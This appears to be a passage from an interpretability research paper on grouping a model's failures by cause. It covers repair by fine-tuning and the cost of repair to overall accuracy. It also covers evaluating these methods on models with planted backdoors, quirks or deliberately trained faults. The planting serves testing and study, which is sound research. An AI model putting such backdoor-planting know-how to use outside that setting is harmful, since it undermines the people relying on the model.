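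Part of the independence on tissue comes from the wrong answers being opposites. Training a model to say "malignant" more often won't stop it from calling benign tissue malignant, which is why dividing the failures into false positives and false negatives scored so well. Three of the eight gradient clusters contained missed cancers. If the other five contained false alarms, and if a repair always worked fully on clusters with the same wrong answer and never on the rest, the average independence would still be about 0.54. The actual score of 0.69 suggests that failures with the same wrong answer also differ in real ways.

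The test also favors gradients because they group failures that call for similar changes to the weights, and fine-tuning makes such changes, as Henn and colleagues point out. The result shows that the groups are useful for planning repairs. It is weaker evidence that the failures in a group share a mechanism, because one change to the last layer could correct errors that began in different places.

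Repairing one type at a time worked much better than repairing them all together. For the first tissue type, accuracy on new failures was 0.91 after fine-tuning on correct cases plus failures of that type, but 0.25 after fine-tuning on correct cases plus all the failures. Even so, a correction that does well in the repair table may not be worth using, because it can lower the model's overall accuracy. After a single-type repair, accuracy on the whole tissue test set fell from 0.91 to 0.86 on average. The repairs made about 9% of the previously correct answers wrong, and since those answers made up 91% of the test set, the losses outweighed the gains.

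### Planted causes

When researchers plant a backdoor, quirk or shortcut, they can count exactly how many failures a method puts in the wrong group. They can also check whether a method that finds no difference between causes would have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing. In six of these models, the researchers first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Their method then found a different circuit for each rule, and neither circuit worked for the other rule. This makes it more plausible that the frequency bands, where the same method found no such difference, share a mechanism.

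Success with planted causes may not carry over to natural failures. Experimenters usually plant one or two causes, give each a clear signal such as a fixed phrase, and include plenty of examples. Natural causes can be rare, overlap, and depend on the topic. Fine-tuning may also create a more distinct mechanism than ordinary training does. Rai's method, for instance, worked much less well on variants of one task than on different tasks.

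The planted answer may not be the only correct one, either. Chen and colleagues criticize benchmarks that build a known circuit into a network and score a method by how closely it recovers that circuit. If the network contains other circuits that do the same job, the benchmark will mark a method wrong for finding one of them. For grouping failures, scoring whether the method separates the inputs correctly is safer than scoring whether it finds particular edges.

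Researchers could make planted tests more realistic. In the date example, they could fine-tune a model to misread some day-first dates and to treat April as having 31 days. Both faults would produce the answer 32, and both should appear across the same topics and date formats, so that neither the output nor the wording reveals the cause. Researchers could then reduce one fault from half the failures to 1% and record the point at which the method stops detecting it. They should also train a model with only one of the faults. If the method divides that model's failures into four stable clusters, an investigator has little reason to conclude that four clusters of natural failures have four causes.
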